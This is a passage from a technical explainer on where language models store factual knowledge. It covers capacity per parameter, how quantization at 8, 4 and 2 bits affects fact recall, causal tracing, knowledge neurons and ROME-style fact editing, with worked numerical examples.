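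However, this evidence comes from testing two models, from 2019 and 2021, on simple prompts that they already answered correctly. Attention did not pick out the answer in about a third of those prompts, so the models must have other ways of recalling a fact.

### How much knowledge fits in a parameter

If models store facts in their weights, we can try to measure how many fit. Real text is unsuitable for this because nobody knows how much information its facts contain. So in *Physics of Language Models*, Allen-Zhu and Li (2024) trained models on invented biographies. Each person had a randomly chosen birth date, birth city, university, major, employer and gender, which together contain 47.6 bits of information.

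Picking one of the 263 possible employers, for example, takes log₂ 263 = 8.0 bits. If a trained model gives the right employer a probability of one half, 1 bit of uncertainty remains, so the model has learned 7.0 bits. The full calculation is

bits per parameter = N × [(log₂ N₀ − name loss) + (log₂ S₀ − attribute loss)] / P

where N is the number of people, N₀ the number of possible names (160 million), S₀ the number of possible combinations of attributes, and P the number of parameters. The two losses are the uncertainty that remains, in bits.

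Models with 1 million to 500 million parameters stored about 2 bits per parameter after seeing every fact 1,000 times, and none exceeded 2.3. With only 100 exposures, they stored about 1 bit per parameter. The models could also use the stored facts, since after Allen-Zhu and Li trained them to answer questions about half of the people, they could answer questions about the other half. At 2 bits per parameter, a model with 7 billion parameters could hold 14 billion bits, which Allen-Zhu and Li estimate is more than the contents of the English Wikipedia and English textbooks combined.

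In *How much do language models memorize?*, Morris, Sitawarin and colleagues (2025) found a higher figure, about 3.6 bits per parameter. They trained small models on more and more random strings, instead of facts, until the total amount memorized stopped growing. Each string had 64 tokens, each drawn from 2,048 possibilities, for a total of 704 bits. The two figures do not contradict each other, because the tests differ. A model that learns biographies must also handle dozens of ways to phrase each fact, which the formula does not count.

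Morris and colleagues also trained their models with 32 bits per weight instead of 16, which raised the average capacity only from 3.51 to 3.83 bits per parameter, or 9%. Most of the bits in a released weight therefore seem to store very little, which helps explain why quantization works as well as it does.

### Capacity at 8 and 4 bits

Allen-Zhu and Li also rounded their trained models with GPTQ. At 8 bits the models kept their full capacity, even those storing 2 bits per parameter. At 4 bits, capacity fell to about 0.7 bits per parameter.

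A 4-bit weight should have enough room for 2 bits of knowledge, and a more recent experiment suggests that rounding causes the loss of knowledge. Paudel and Sheshappanavar (2026), in *Linger and Lose*, used the same kind of biographies and gave each model slightly more information than it could store. They either rounded a model after training or trained it at low precision from the start. The table shows bits of knowledge per parameter for models with about 25 million parameters. At 16 bits, the models stored 1.72 bits per parameter.

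| | 8 bits | 4 bits | 3 bits |
|---|---|---|---|
| Round-to-nearest after training | 1.71 | 0.14 | 0.00 |
| AWQ after training | 1.67 | 0.12 | 0.00 |
| GPTQ after training | 1.67 | 0.14 | 0.00 |
| Low-precision training, standard schedule | 1.59 | 1.00 | 0.55 |
| Low-precision training, improved schedule | 1.68 | 1.23 | 0.90 |

With the improved schedule, which lowers the learning rate only near the end of training, the 4-bit model stored 71% as much knowledge as the 16-bit model. Rounding the weights after training preserved less than a tenth. So 4-bit weights can hold much more knowledge than the usual methods preserve. GPTQ did worse here than in Allen-Zhu and Li's tests (0.14 against 0.7), possibly because Allen-Zhu and Li report the best result over many models, while Paudel and Sheshappanavar gave their models more facts than they could hold.

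These numbers should not be read as forecasts for a released model. Good 4-bit versions of Qwen3.6 27B lost only a few of their facts on Migdał's test, far fewer than nine tenths. The released model is about 1,000 times larger and probably less tightly packed with facts. Allen-Zhu and Li found that mixing junk into the training text can waste most of a model's capacity. When seven eighths of the text described people who each appeared less than once on average, the models stored 20 times less about the people who appeared 100 times than they did without the junk. Web text contains many such one-off details. Morris and colleagues report that models trained on ordinary text memorize until they are full and then shift towards general patterns, so some of a full model's capacity may hold something other than facts.

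The measure can also exaggerate how much knowledge a model has lost. It adds up the model's uncertainty over all attributes, so a few very confident mistakes can cancel the credit for everything else, and Paudel and Sheshappanavar count any negative total as zero. This happened when they trained models whose weights could take only three values. On the standard schedule, measured capacity rose and then fell to 9% of the 16-bit figure, while perplexity was only 1.58 times as high. The whole drop came from the birth month, which the models had never learned to predict but became extremely overconfident about. Their other predictions did not change, and Paudel and Sheshappanavar leave open how much knowledge the models had lost.

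The experiments suggest that 8 bits are enough even for a model packed with facts, and that at 4 bits the result depends on the method as well as the number of bits. They rounded the whole model, so they don't show whether the feed-forward layers need more bits than attention.

### Whether attention stores facts too

Any matrix can contain an outer product, including the weight matrices in attention heads. Each head multiplies the vectors it reads by these matrices before adding the result to the stream, so in principle it could turn "France" into "Paris" in the same way as the two-fact matrix.

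Geva, Bastings and colleagues looked for such pairs. When an attention layer picked out the answer, they checked whether any head's weights, applied to one of the subject's tokens, ranked the answer among the top ten words in the vocabulary. They found such a head in 30.2% of cases for GPT-2 and 39.3% for GPT-J. In GPT-2 the pairs were spread over about 150 heads, mostly in the upper half of the model, and some heads held hundreds of pairs. The check is approximate, because the heads in a running model receive the enriched subject rather than the raw token. But the vocabulary has about 50,000 words, so the answer is unlikely to rank in the top ten by chance.

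Allen-Zhu and Li tested whether attention can store facts by removing every feed-forward layer before training. After 1,000 exposures to each fact, the models still stored about 2 bits per parameter, so attention can store facts about as densely as a complete model does. But a model without feed-forward layers has only about a third as many weights per block, so it holds fewer facts in total. The result also doesn't show that attention stores many facts when feed-forward layers are present.

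In these models, feed-forward layers hold two thirds of the weights in each block. If a model stores 2 bits of knowledge per parameter, all of it in the feed-forward layers, those layers must hold about 3 bits for each of their own parameters, ignoring the vocabulary matrices. No model in the biography experiments stored more than 2.3 bits per parameter. Morris and colleagues' figure of 3.6 for random strings means that 3 is not impossible, but it seems more likely that attention holds some of the knowledge, at least in models close to their limit.

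Two other results suggest that feed-forward layers help store facts. When models saw each fact 100 times instead of 1,000, removing these layers lowered capacity per parameter by a factor of more than 1.5, so models seem to learn facts faster when they have feed-forward layers. Fewer exposures are more realistic, because many facts in real training data are rare. Allen-Zhu and Li also trained models in which 32 feed-forward experts held about 94% of the weights in each block. Ordinary models stored only 1.3 times as much per parameter as these models, so feed-forward weights can hold many facts.

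Allen-Zhu and Li suspect that models spread knowledge over many layers. They mention that when a model is storing almost as much knowledge as it can, removing its last layer can destroy much more than that layer's share. They give no figures, and the loss could partly reflect damage to the model's ability to output answers. If they are right, protecting a few layers and heavily compressing the others could lose facts that depend on both.

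Model families may also differ in whether they depend more on feed-forward or attention layers to recall facts. In *Do All Autoregressive Transformers Remember Facts the Same Way?*, Choe, Cho and colleagues (2025) applied causal tracing to 100 facts that each model knew. This method corrupts the tokens that name a fact's subject, then restores one internal state at a time to see which ones bring the answer back. Restoring early feed-forward layers helped most in GPT-2 XL and Llama-3.2-1B, while restoring early attention layers helped most in Qwen-2.5-1.5B and a DeepSeek model of the same size.

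A second test gave a different result. Choe and colleagues restored the internal state but kept the attention layers corrupted. If those layers held the facts, this should have removed most of the benefit of restoring the state, but it made little difference in Qwen and DeepSeek. They concluded that the test does not suppress attention strongly enough and ran a third, which sets the outputs of five consecutive layers to zero. They report that the third test confirms the role of early attention.

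The finding deserves some caution, since the researchers adopted the third test after the second had gone against the hypothesis. The DeepSeek model is also a retrained version of a Qwen model, so the two belong to the same family. Early attention also carries information from the earlier words of a name to the last one, for example from "Beats" to "Music", so restoring it may produce the same result by restoring information about who or what the subject is.

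Still, a compression scheme designed around GPT-2 or Llama may not suit Qwen, and many of the compression studies use Qwen models.

### Facts that a model stores but cannot reach

A model may answer a question wrongly even when it has stored the fact. In *Empty Shelves or Lost Keys?*, Calderon, Ben-David and colleagues (2026) distinguish facts that a model has encoded from facts that it can recall when asked. They tested 13 models on 2,150 facts from Wikipedia, sampling eight answers to every question.

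A fact counts as encoded if the model, given the Wikipedia text up to the point where the answer appears, can supply the answer either by continuing the text or by answering a question about it. A fact counts as known only if the model also passes four questions without the surrounding text, two in the original direction (where did Oasis play their first gig?) and two in reverse (which band played its first gig at the Boardwalk club?). The model passes a question if more than half of its gradable answers are correct.

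The strongest models, including GPT-5 and Gemini 3 Pro, had encoded 95% to 98% of the facts but failed to recall between a quarter and a third of them directly. When the models could reason in writing before answering, which Calderon and colleagues call thinking, they still failed to recall 11% to 12%. In the Gemma 3 family, the share of facts the models had not encoded fell from 85% at 1 billion parameters to 23% at 27 billion, and a growing share of the remaining errors involved facts they had encoded.

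Part of the gap comes from the definitions. If a model had a 90% chance of passing each question or task, independently of the others, it would pass at least one of two encoding tasks 99% of the time but all four questions only 66% of the time. A model's successes on one fact are hardly independent, so the real distortion must be smaller. The gap also remains when each direction is measured separately. GPT-5 recalled 82.9% of its encoded facts when asked in the original direction and 74% in reverse.

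Calderon and colleagues found that Gemini 3 Pro had encoded 99.5% of the facts from the most visited Wikipedia pages and 94.5% of those from the least visited. Of the encoded facts, it could directly recall 84.6% of the popular ones but only 63.3% of the obscure ones. If a model can only barely recall many obscure facts at full precision, the small changes that compression makes to its weights could be enough to prevent recall. That would fit Migdał's observation that quantization removed the most obscure facts first, although Calderon and colleagues did not compare models before and after compression.

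A model can fail to produce an answer that it can recognize. Nearly all of the models did worse on reverse questions than on direct ones when they had to write the answer, but no worse when they chose it from a list. Wen and colleagues found the same weakness in a pruned Qwen3-8B.

In models optimized for thinking, thinking recovered 40% to 65% of the facts they had encoded but could not recall directly, compared with at most 20% of the facts they had not encoded. Since the questions needed no chain of deductions, this suggests that thinking mostly helps a model reach facts it has already stored. If compression mainly blocks access to stored facts, letting the compressed model think might restore some of the lost answers without more memory for weights, though its replies would be slower.

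The same method could show whether compression erases a fact or only makes it harder to recall. The test would take questions that the full-precision model answers correctly and the compressed model does not, then give the compressed model the original Wikipedia passage up to the answer. If it completes the passage correctly, it still stores the fact but can't recall it from the question, possibly because of damage to the attention layers that pick out the answer. If it fails, the stored association has probably been lost, and extra precision in the weights that held it would be the more promising remedy.

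## How researchers find the layers and neurons a fact depends on

To give extra precision to the weights a fact depends on, a developer first has to find them. The best-known method is causal tracing, which Meng, Bau and colleagues (2022) introduced in *Locating and Editing Factual Associations in GPT*. It shows roughly where a model carries a fact, but it is a poor guide to which layer to change.

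### Causal tracing on one prompt

Take the prompt "The Space Needle is in downtown", which GPT-2 XL should complete with "Seattle". The subject consists of three tokens, "Space", "Need" and "le". The researcher runs the model three times:

1. In the clean run, the model reads the prompt normally. The researcher saves the residual stream at every token and layer.
2. In the corrupted run, the researcher adds random noise to the vectors of the three subject tokens before the first block. The noise has three times the standard deviation of ordinary token vectors, so the model can hardly tell what the subject is, and "Seattle" becomes less likely.
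3. In the restored run, the noise stays, but the researcher overwrites the stream at one token and one layer with the saved clean vector. The later layers then run as usual.

If "Seattle" becomes likely again, the restored vector carried information that the answer needs. The indirect effect of a state is the probability it brings back, and the average indirect effect (AIE) is its mean over N facts:

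AIE = (1/N) × Σₙ [Pₙ(answer, state restored) − Pₙ(answer, corrupted)]

The total effect is the clean probability minus the corrupted one, so it measures the lost probability that restoration could recover. The table gives invented figures for restoring layer 15 at the last subject token.

| Fact | Clean | Corrupted | Restored | Indirect effect |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Space Needle → Seattle | 90% | 5% | 65% | 60 points |
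| Beats Music → Apple | 40% | 10% | 25% | 15 points |
| Windows Media Player → Microsoft | 80% | 20% | 20% | 0 points |

The average indirect effect is 25 points and the average total effect is 58.3, so restoring this state recovers 43% of what the noise removed. The average doesn't show that restoring it has no effect on the third fact.

### Results for GPT-2 XL

Meng and colleagues traced 1,000 facts that the 48-layer GPT-2 XL completed correctly. Adding noise to the subject's token embeddings lowered the average probability of the right answer from 27.0% to 8.5%, a drop of about 18.6 points. Restoring the residual stream at layer 15 of the last subject token recovered 8.7 points, nearly half of the drop. Restoring states near the end of the network at the last prompt token also had large effects, which is unsurprising because the model is about to write the answer there.

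The stream at layer 15 contains the outputs of all earlier layers, so this peak doesn't show which layers supplied the information. Meng and colleagues therefore restored the outputs of feed-forward and attention layers separately. Restoring a single layer's output had almost no effect, so they restored ten neighbouring layers at a time. At the last subject token, restoring feed-forward layers recovered up to 6.6 points, with the peak around layer 17, while restoring attention layers recovered only 1.6. At the last token of the prompt, however, restoring ten attention layers around layer 32 recovered about 8 points. These results fit the three-stage account of recall, in which feed-forward layers add information about the subject and attention later retrieves the answer, but they don't show that feed-forward layers matter more overall.

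In a further test, the researchers restored the residual stream at the last subject token but kept the feed-forward layers there frozen in their corrupted state. Restoring the lowest layers no longer helped, but restoring higher ones still did. This is consistent with the middle feed-forward layers turning a name into facts about the person or thing it names, since early states would still need that step and later states would already contain its result. Freezing attention produced no such difference.

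The layers and token that matter most vary between facts. When Meng and colleagues chose the best ten feed-forward layers and the best token separately for each fact, the probability of the answer recovered to 23.6% on average, compared with 15.0% when they used the best single choice for all facts. Some of this gap comes from picking the highest of many noisy values, but individual traces also differ. For Windows Media Player, the decisive token was "Windows", not the last word of the name.

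### Noise, windows and wording

The sharp peak in the feed-forward layers partly depends on how researchers corrupt the subject. In *Towards Best Practices of Activation Patching in Language Models*, Zhang and Nanda (2023) replaced the subject with a similar one (for example, the Eiffel Tower with the Colosseum) instead of adding noise. On 145 prompt pairs in GPT-2 XL, adding noise gave peaks two to five times as high as replacing the subject did. They suspect that noise creates vectors unlike those the model processed in training, so some of the damage is unrelated to the missing fact. Their evidence for this comes from a different task, and they do not conclude that the results with noise are wrong.

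Restoring several layers together also exaggerates the peak. When the input was corrupted with noise, restoring windows of 3, 5 and 10 feed-forward layers gave peaks 1.40, 1.75 and 1.59 times as high as the sum of the same layers' separate effects. The layers may do something jointly that none does alone, or the window may keep corrupted information out. Either way, the effect comes from the whole window, so a peak reported at layer 17 does not show that layer 17 in particular is responsible.

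Even the importance of the last subject token depends on the measure. Zhang and Nanda replaced the subjects and compared the total effect of the last subject token with that of the middle subject tokens. The ratio was 4.33 when they measured the probability of the right answer, but only 1.22 when they measured the gap between the scores of the right answer and a wrong one.

Rewording a prompt can move the peak too. *KnowledgeDebugger* (2026) traced "Paris" to layer 16 with the prompt "The Eiffel Tower is in the middle of", to layer 12 with "You can find the Eiffel Tower in the city of", and to layer 20 with a prompt about the most iconic structure. These are single examples, so they don't show how often the peak moves. But a compressed model has to handle every wording, so a developer relying on tracing would have to protect a band of layers.

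### Newer models

Tracing a base model may not show which layers matter in the chat model built from it. *Moir* (2026) traced three models before and after instruction tuning, using 100 prompts for each. The tracing results kept the same general shape after tuning, but in Qwen3 the peak in the feed-forward layers moved from layer 8 to layer 14.

The relative importance of attention also varies between models. Choe and colleagues found that early attention contributes more in Qwen-2.5-1.5B than in GPT-2 XL, but Qwen still depends on its feed-forward layers. When they restored the clean state but left corruption in the feed-forward layers with the most concentrated effects, 84% of the tracing effect disappeared. Models within one family differ as well. Switching off early feed-forward layers did the most harm in Llama-3.1-8B, while switching off early attention did the most harm in Llama-3.2-3B.

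*Factual Access States in Diffusion Language Models* (2026) found an early feed-forward peak in LLaDA-8B, which fills in masked words instead of writing from left to right. Restoring the feed-forward outputs of layers 0 to 8 at the subject gave a recovery score of 0.917, compared with 0.967 for all layers. But restoring complete blocks gave scores between 0.946 and 1.012, whether in the early layers, the late layers, both groups or the whole stack. A clean state at either depth was enough to recover the fact, so a high score does not show that the model computes the fact at that depth.

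In mixture-of-experts models, a router sends each token to only a few of the feed-forward networks, or experts, in a layer. Lu, Modarressi and colleagues (2026), in *Expert-Aware Causal Tracing of Factual Recall in Sparse MoE Language Models*, asked whether a single expert could account for a layer's effect. They used 128 facts to choose a layer and an expert in each of two models, then tested the choice on 128 other facts. The table shows how much each restoration widened the gap between the scores of the right answer and a chosen wrong one.

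| | Qwen3-30B-A3B | Mixtral-8x7B |
|---|---|---|
| Experts per layer, and number active | 128, 8 active | 8, 2 active |
| Layer chosen | 44 of 48 | 19 of 32 |
| Whole layer restored | 0.90 | 0.46 |
| Chosen expert restored | 0.46 | 0.10 |
| Other active experts, average | 0.06 | 0.27 |

In Qwen3, one expert out of 128 accounted for about half of the layer's effect. In Mixtral, the chosen expert did worse than the other active ones, partly because the average includes prompts for which the router did not select it. The pair of experts the router selected beat random pairs by 0.30. Lu and colleagues restored states only at the last token of the prompt, where late layers help produce the answer, so the choice of layer 44 does not contradict the earlier peak at the subject. Restoring the Qwen3 expert never made the right answer the model's top choice, which suggests that protecting that expert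 alone would save few facts.

### Scoring single neurons

Other methods look for individual feed-forward neurons. Dai, Dong and colleagues (2021), in *Knowledge Neurons in Pretrained Transformers*, used integrated gradients. They raised a neuron's activation from zero to its normal value a in 20 steps, measured at each step how fast the probability of the right answer was changing, and combined the slopes:

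score ≈ (a/20) × Σₖ slope of P(answer) at activation (k/20) × a

The slope at the neuron's normal value can be misleading on its own. For example, if the probability climbs from 10% to 80% over the first half of the range and then stays flat, the slope at the normal value is zero even though the neuron adds 70 percentage points. The sum over all steps recovers roughly that figure.

Dai and colleagues applied this method to BERT-base, which has 36,864 feed-forward neurons. For each fact they used several differently worded prompts and kept only neurons that scored highly on most of them, to exclude neurons that respond to wording. About four neurons per fact remained. Setting their activations to zero lowered the probability of the right answer by 29% on average, and doubling them raised it by 31%. Making the same changes to neurons chosen for their high activation changed the probability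 by less than 2%.

The number of neurons is small because Dai and colleagues adjusted a threshold until the average was between two and five. *What does the Knowledge Neuron Thesis Have to do with Knowledge?* (2024) shows that the same procedure can be tuned to return two to five neurons for grammatical patterns too. Removing a fact's neurons left most of the answer's probability intact, so the fact depends only partly on them. When Meng and colleagues edited such neurons to change facts in GPT-2 XL, the model assigned the new answer a higher probability than the original in 28.7% of cases, hardly more than the 22.2% before any edit.

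Yu and Ananiadou (2023), in *Neuron-Level Knowledge Attribution in Large Language Models*, proposed a cheaper score that needs no gradients. If x is the residual stream at the last token before a neuron adds its output v, the score is

score = log P(answer | x + v) − log P(answer | x)

where P comes from applying the model's final matrix directly to the vector. Suppose a vocabulary has four words with scores of 1, 2, 3 and 4, so the first word has a probability of 3.2%. A neuron that adds 3, 1, 1 and 1 raises this to 19.7%, which earns it log(19.7/3.2) ≈ 1.8. A neuron that adds 6, 4, 4 and 4 earns the same, because adding an equal amount to every word changes nothing.

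For each question, Yu and Ananiadou zeroed the ten highest-scoring of Llama-7B's roughly 350,000 feed-forward neurons. The average probability of the right answer fell from 21.5% to 9.2%. When they instead zeroed the ten neurons with the largest coefficients, the probability rose slightly, to 22.9%, so a strongly active neuron is not necessarily important.

The high-scoring neurons were in the upper half of the network, while tracing GPT-2 XL pointed to middle layers, because the two methods examine different steps of recall. The score is high for neurons that directly promote the answer at the last token, so it misses early neurons that carry information about the subject. To find those, Yu and Ananiadou measured which earlier outputs best match the keys of the neurons that promote the answer. They traced a chain from early and middle feed-forward layers through attention to the late neurons.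 Protecting only the neurons at the end of that chain would leave the earlier steps exposed to rounding errors.

### Rewriting a fact with ROME

Meng and colleagues used tracing to decide where to rewrite facts. Their method, Rank-One Model Editing (ROME), changes the down projection of one middle feed-forward layer. It treats this matrix as a memory, like the two-fact matrix for France and Japan.

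To make GPT-2 XL place the Space Needle in Paris, ROME first needs a key. It runs 50 short random texts that end in "Space Needle" and averages the neuron coefficients at the last token. It then searches for a value, an output vector that makes the model answer "Paris" without much changing how it continues "Space Needle is a". Finally, it writes the pair into the matrix W:

new W = W + Λ(C⁻¹k)ᵀ, where Λ = (v − Wk) / ((C⁻¹k)ᵀk)

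Here k is the key, v is the value, and v − Wk is the difference between the wanted output and the current one. C records which keys occur together in Wikipedia text, so that the change disturbs other facts as little as possible.

In the two-fact matrix, C drops out because the keys have length 1 and are at right angles. Suppose France should now lead to Rome, (1, 3), instead of Paris, (2, 1). The difference is (−1, 2). Multiplying it by the France key and adding the result changes the rows from (0.4, 2.2) and (2.2, −0.4) to (−0.2, 3.4) and (1.4, 1.2). Reading France now gives

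0.6 × (−0.2, 3.4) + 0.8 × (1.4, 1.2) = (1.0, 3.0)

and reading Japan still gives (−1.0, 2.0), which is Tokyo. All four weights changed, but only one fact did.

After an edit to GPT-2 XL, the new answer was more probable than the old one in nearly every case, and in 96.4% of cases when the prompt was reworded. For similar subjects that the edit should not affect, the original answer still ranked higher 75.4% of the time, compared with 78.1% before the edit. Edits carried over to reworded prompts best when made at the last subject token around layer 18, close to where tracing found the largest effect. Meng and colleagues took this as confirmation that the middle feed-forward layers store the facts.

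### Tracing is a poor guide to the best layer to edit

That agreement is between averages. Hase, Bansal and colleagues (2023), in *Does Localization Inform Editing?*, checked whether it holds for individual facts. They traced 652 facts that GPT-J knew, then used ROME to edit each one at nine of the model's 28 layers. They scored an edit by the share of the possible improvement it achieved:

rewrite score = (P(new answer) after − P(new answer) before) / (1 − P(new answer) before)

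Facts with a stronger tracing effect at a layer were generally not easier to rewrite there, though they should be if tracing shows where to edit. The correlation between tracing effect and rewrite score was close to zero in most layers and slightly negative (−0.13) at layer 6, ROME's usual choice. The next table shows how much of the variation in rewrite scores each piece of information predicts.

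| Information used | Variation explained |
|---|---|
| Which layer was edited | 94.7% |
| Tracing effect at that layer | 1.6% |
| Both | 94.8% |

The contrast is less dramatic than it looks because ROME's average score was above 96% at every layer except the last. Much of the 94.7% must therefore come from the last layer doing badly, and tracing had little other variation to predict. The results for reworded prompts are more informative because success varied more. There, the layer explained 27.9% of the variation, and adding the tracing effect raised this only to 30.3%. Hase and colleagues also tried other changes, including erasing and strengthening facts, using four editing methods. Tracing added at most 3.2 percentage points to the explained variation in rewrite scores, with the largest gain in an artificial task that put the same kind of noise into the prompt as tracing does.

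One possible reason is that each layer adds its output to the residual stream. Suppose layers 5, 6 and 7 add 1, 2 and 1 to Seattle's lead over Paris, and layer 10 adds nothing. Tracing would point to layers 5 to 7. But an edit that makes layer 10 add 5 to the score of "Paris" would reverse the answer just as well, because 5 is more than the lead of 4 from the earlier layers. Hase and colleagues write, "Many layers could store a fact, and it happens that some do."

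A successful edit is therefore weak evidence that a fact was stored where the edit took place. Wang and Veitch (2025), in *Does Editing Provide Evidence for Localization?*, found the same problem when editing Alpaca-7B for truthfulness. With a standard intervention, 16 attention heads picked out by a probe worked much better than random heads. Once they optimized the intervention for each set of heads, random heads often worked just as well. Five of 24 randomly chosen heads were enough on their own. These experiments changed a general tendency rather than single facts, but they show that comparisons between locations can depend on how well the researcher tuned the edit at each one.

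### Where tracing does help

Hase and colleagues still see some value in tracing. It correctly identified the last subject token as the best position to edit, at least on average. Tracing results averaged over many facts can also match the average success of edits, even if they fail to do so for single facts. *Knowledge Editing for Masked Diffusion Language Models* (2026) compared tracing effects with edit success across layers and found a correlation of 0.98 in LLaDA but only 0.33 in Dream, where edits also worked well at many layers that tracing ranked low. *Localizing and Editing Knowledge in Large Audio-Language Models* (2026) reports that edits worked better at layers and words with larger indirect effects.

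Tracing seems to offer only a small gain over a simple rule for choosing layers. *Towards Localized and Disentangled Knowledge Editing for Multimodal Large Language Models* (2026) compared editing layers chosen by tracing with editing the last three layers, on a version of Gemma 3 that handles images. Tracing raised the success rate of edits from 94.8% to 95.2%. The score on a stricter test of generalization rose from 70.9% to 75.0%, but the score on the matching test of side effects worsened from 19.8% to 17.4%. *Golden Layers and Where to Find Them* (2026) found that one fixed layer, chosen by trying edits on many facts, does nearly as well as the best layer for each fact. That fits Hase and colleagues' finding that an edit's success depends on the layer and hardly at all on the trace for the individual fact.

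*Mechanistic Unlearning* (2024) argues that tracing finds the wrong parts to edit, because it favours components that extract an answer over those that look up the fact and add it to the residual stream. In the paper's measurements, edits guided by tracing changed a larger share of the extraction weights than of the lookup weights. It also argues that this makes edits less robust, and that targeting the lookup layers works better. If so, locating facts can guide edits, but only with a method that separates lookup from extraction.

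Tracing where information passes through a model does not necessarily show which layers would benefit from editing or extra precision. Tracing replaces a badly corrupted state with a clean one, and ROME makes a large, deliberate change to the weights, whereas rounding introduces many small errors in all the weights at once. A layer with a large tracing effect might favor the right answer so strongly that these errors rarely matter, while a layer with a small effect might pass on errors that change the answer when two candidates are almost equally likely.

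## How rounding errors disturb the recall of a fact

Rounding changes an answer only when the error is larger than the right answer's lead over the next candidate. At 4 bits, most right answers keep their lead, and those that lose it often do so narrowly. At 2 bits, common quantization methods break some layers completely. In both cases, much of the error in a layer comes from earlier layers, so extra precision in the layer where a fact goes wrong may not help much.

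### Rounding the two-fact matrix

The two-fact matrix turned France, (0.6, 0.8), into Paris, (2, 1), and Japan, (0.8, −0.6), into Tokyo, (−1, 2). Suppose the final matrix scores each word by the dot product of the output and the word's vector. Paris and Tokyo keep the same vectors, and a rival answer, Lyon, has the vector (1.5, 1.8). With exact weights, for France, Paris scores 2 × 2 + 1 × 1 = 5.0 and Lyon scores 2 × 1.5 + 1 × 1.8 = 4.8, so Paris leads by 0.2. For Japan, Tokyo leads Lyon by 2.9.

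The next table shows the four weights rounded as one group, using the recipe given earlier. Their range is 2.6, so the step is 0.17 at 4 bits, 0.37 at 3 bits and 0.87 at 2 bits.

| | Row 1 | Row 2 | Output for France | Lead of Paris | Lead of Tokyo |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Exact | 0.40, 2.20 | 2.20, −0.40 | (2.00, 1.00) | 0.20 | 2.90 |
| 4 bits | 0.35, 2.25 | 2.25, −0.35 | (2.01, 1.07) | 0.15 | 3.09 |
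| 3 bits | 0.37, 2.23 | 2.23, −0.37 | (2.01, 1.04) | 0.17 | 3.00 |
| 2 bits | 0.00, 2.60 | 2.60, 0.00 | (2.08, 1.56) | −0.21 | 4.32 |

Rounding to 2 bits changes the answer for France to Lyon, while the same four errors increase Tokyo's lead. Rounding to 3 bits does slightly better than rounding to 4 because the coarser grid happens to fall closer to these weights.

The output that produces the wrong answer is still very similar to the correct output. The cosine similarity between (2.08, 1.56) and (2, 1) is 0.98, on a scale where 1 means two vectors point the same way and 0 means they are at right angles.

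An error in the input can do the same harm. If all four weights stay exact but the key for France changes from (0.6, 0.8) to (0.7, 0.7), as rounding in earlier layers might cause, the output becomes (1.82, 1.26) and Lyon scores 0.10 higher than Paris. Storing this matrix in more bits would not correct the answer, because its weights were already exact.

### Errors that add up and leads that are small

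In a real model, each block passes on errors from earlier blocks and adds its own. *Quantization Degradation in Large Language Models* (2026) separates the two by running each block at full precision on the inputs from the quantized model, so that any error in the output is inherited. The gain is the relative size of the error after the block divided by its relative size before the block. A gain above 1 means the block amplifies earlier errors, and a gain below 1 means it dampens them.

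How fast errors grow also depends on their directions. If each of 32 blocks added an error of size 1, the total would be 32 if all the errors pointed the same way, but only about √32, or 5.7, if their directions were unrelated. *Why Does Post-Training Quantization Work?* (2026) reports that the new error from a block tends to point against the error already in the residual stream and cancels part of it. This may help explain why a model can keep working after every weight matrix is rounded.

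Whether the remaining error changes an answer depends on the model's lead, which is the difference in probability between its best and second-best options. *Accuracy is Not All You Need* (Dutta, Kwatra and colleagues, 2024) found that answers changed mostly where the lead was small. On MMLU, the lead of Llama-2-70B averaged 0.76 when the model was right and 0.43 when it was wrong. Rounding the model to 4 bits with AWQ changed 3.8% of its right answers and 9.5% of its wrong ones.

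*The Vulnerability Window* (2026) turns this into a formula. If rounding adds normally distributed noise with standard deviation σ to a lead m, then

P(answer reverses) = Φ(−|m| / σ)

where Φ is the cumulative normal distribution. A lead of half a standard deviation reverses 31% of the time, and a lead of two standard deviations only 2% of the time. The paper tested the formula on reward models, which score the quality of answers, so it is not evidence about facts. In 30 combinations of model and quantizer, at least 88.9% of the reversals happened where the lead was smaller than 2σ.

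### Facts that survive 4 bits and facts that do not

In *From Signal Degradation to Computation Collapse*, Zhou, Cao and colleagues examined what happens inside a model when it loses a fact. They used GPTQ to round four models and tested them on ParaRel, a set of facts covering 39 relations, with prompts such as "The capital of [X] is". For each model, they divided the facts it knew at full precision into those the 4-bit version still got right and those it lost.

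| Model | Known at full precision | Lost at 4 bits | Share lost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B | 7,777 | 2,116 | 27% |
| Qwen3-8B | 4,055 | 497 | 12% |
| Mistral-7B | 4,294 | 507 | 12% |
| Gemma-2-9B | 6,375 | 774 | 12% |

These shares are higher than the usual drop in accuracy at 4 bits. They leave out facts that only the 4-bit version got right, and each fact was tested with a single prompt, with only the model's top next token counted. The loss also depends on the rounding method. When Zhou and colleagues rounded Llama with AWQ, it recalled 28% of the facts it had lost with GPTQ.

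They then compared the quantized models with the originals on the lost facts. The next table shows the results for Llama. Most were measured at the last token of the subject, where earlier work located the recall of facts.

| | 4 bits | 2 bits |
|---|---|---|
| Rank of the right answer | Usually in the top five | In the thousands |
| Gate inputs with the wrong sign | Few | Over 30% |
| Overlap of the most active neurons | High | About 0.1 |
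| Similarity of feed-forward output | About 0.8 | Near 0 |
| Overlap of error with the main directions of the signal | About 0.3 | About 0.8 |

A change in the sign of a gate input can switch a neuron on or off because of the SiLU curve. Zhou and colleagues compared the most active 1% of neurons in each layer by dividing the number that both versions shared by the number of distinct neurons across the two sets. Llama has about 14,300 neurons per layer, so each set contains about 143, and an overlap of 0.1 means that the sets shared only about 26.

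At 2 bits, recall fell to zero and the model tended to produce "the" or a full stop. Attention also failed, spreading over many tokens instead of concentrating on a few. The 2-bit version made with AWQ was no better. In its middle layers, nearly 80% of gate inputs had the wrong sign, compared with the 50% that random signs would give.

Zhou and colleagues conclude that models fail in two ways. In signal degradation, which they saw at 4 bits, the model performs the same computation less precisely. In computation collapse, which they saw at 2 bits, the components stop functioning. Singh and Sajjad also found little sign of broken components at 4 and 8 bits, as the number of dead neurons (those that hardly ever activate) changed little.

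The contrast between 4 and 2 bits is convincing, but the damage at 4 bits is larger than the phrase "less precisely" suggests. A cosine similarity of 0.8 means an angle of 37 degrees, so the output's error component is three quarters as large as its correct component. The two-fact matrix failed to recall Paris even at a similarity of 0.98.

At 4 bits, some of the error falls on directions that the model uses, where it can raise the score of a competing answer. The 50 main directions of the error overlap with the 50 main directions of the original activations by 0.3, while two random sets of 50 directions in Llama's 4,096-dimensional stream would overlap by only about 0.01. The error is therefore not quite random noise, though Zhou and colleagues say that it resembles noise.

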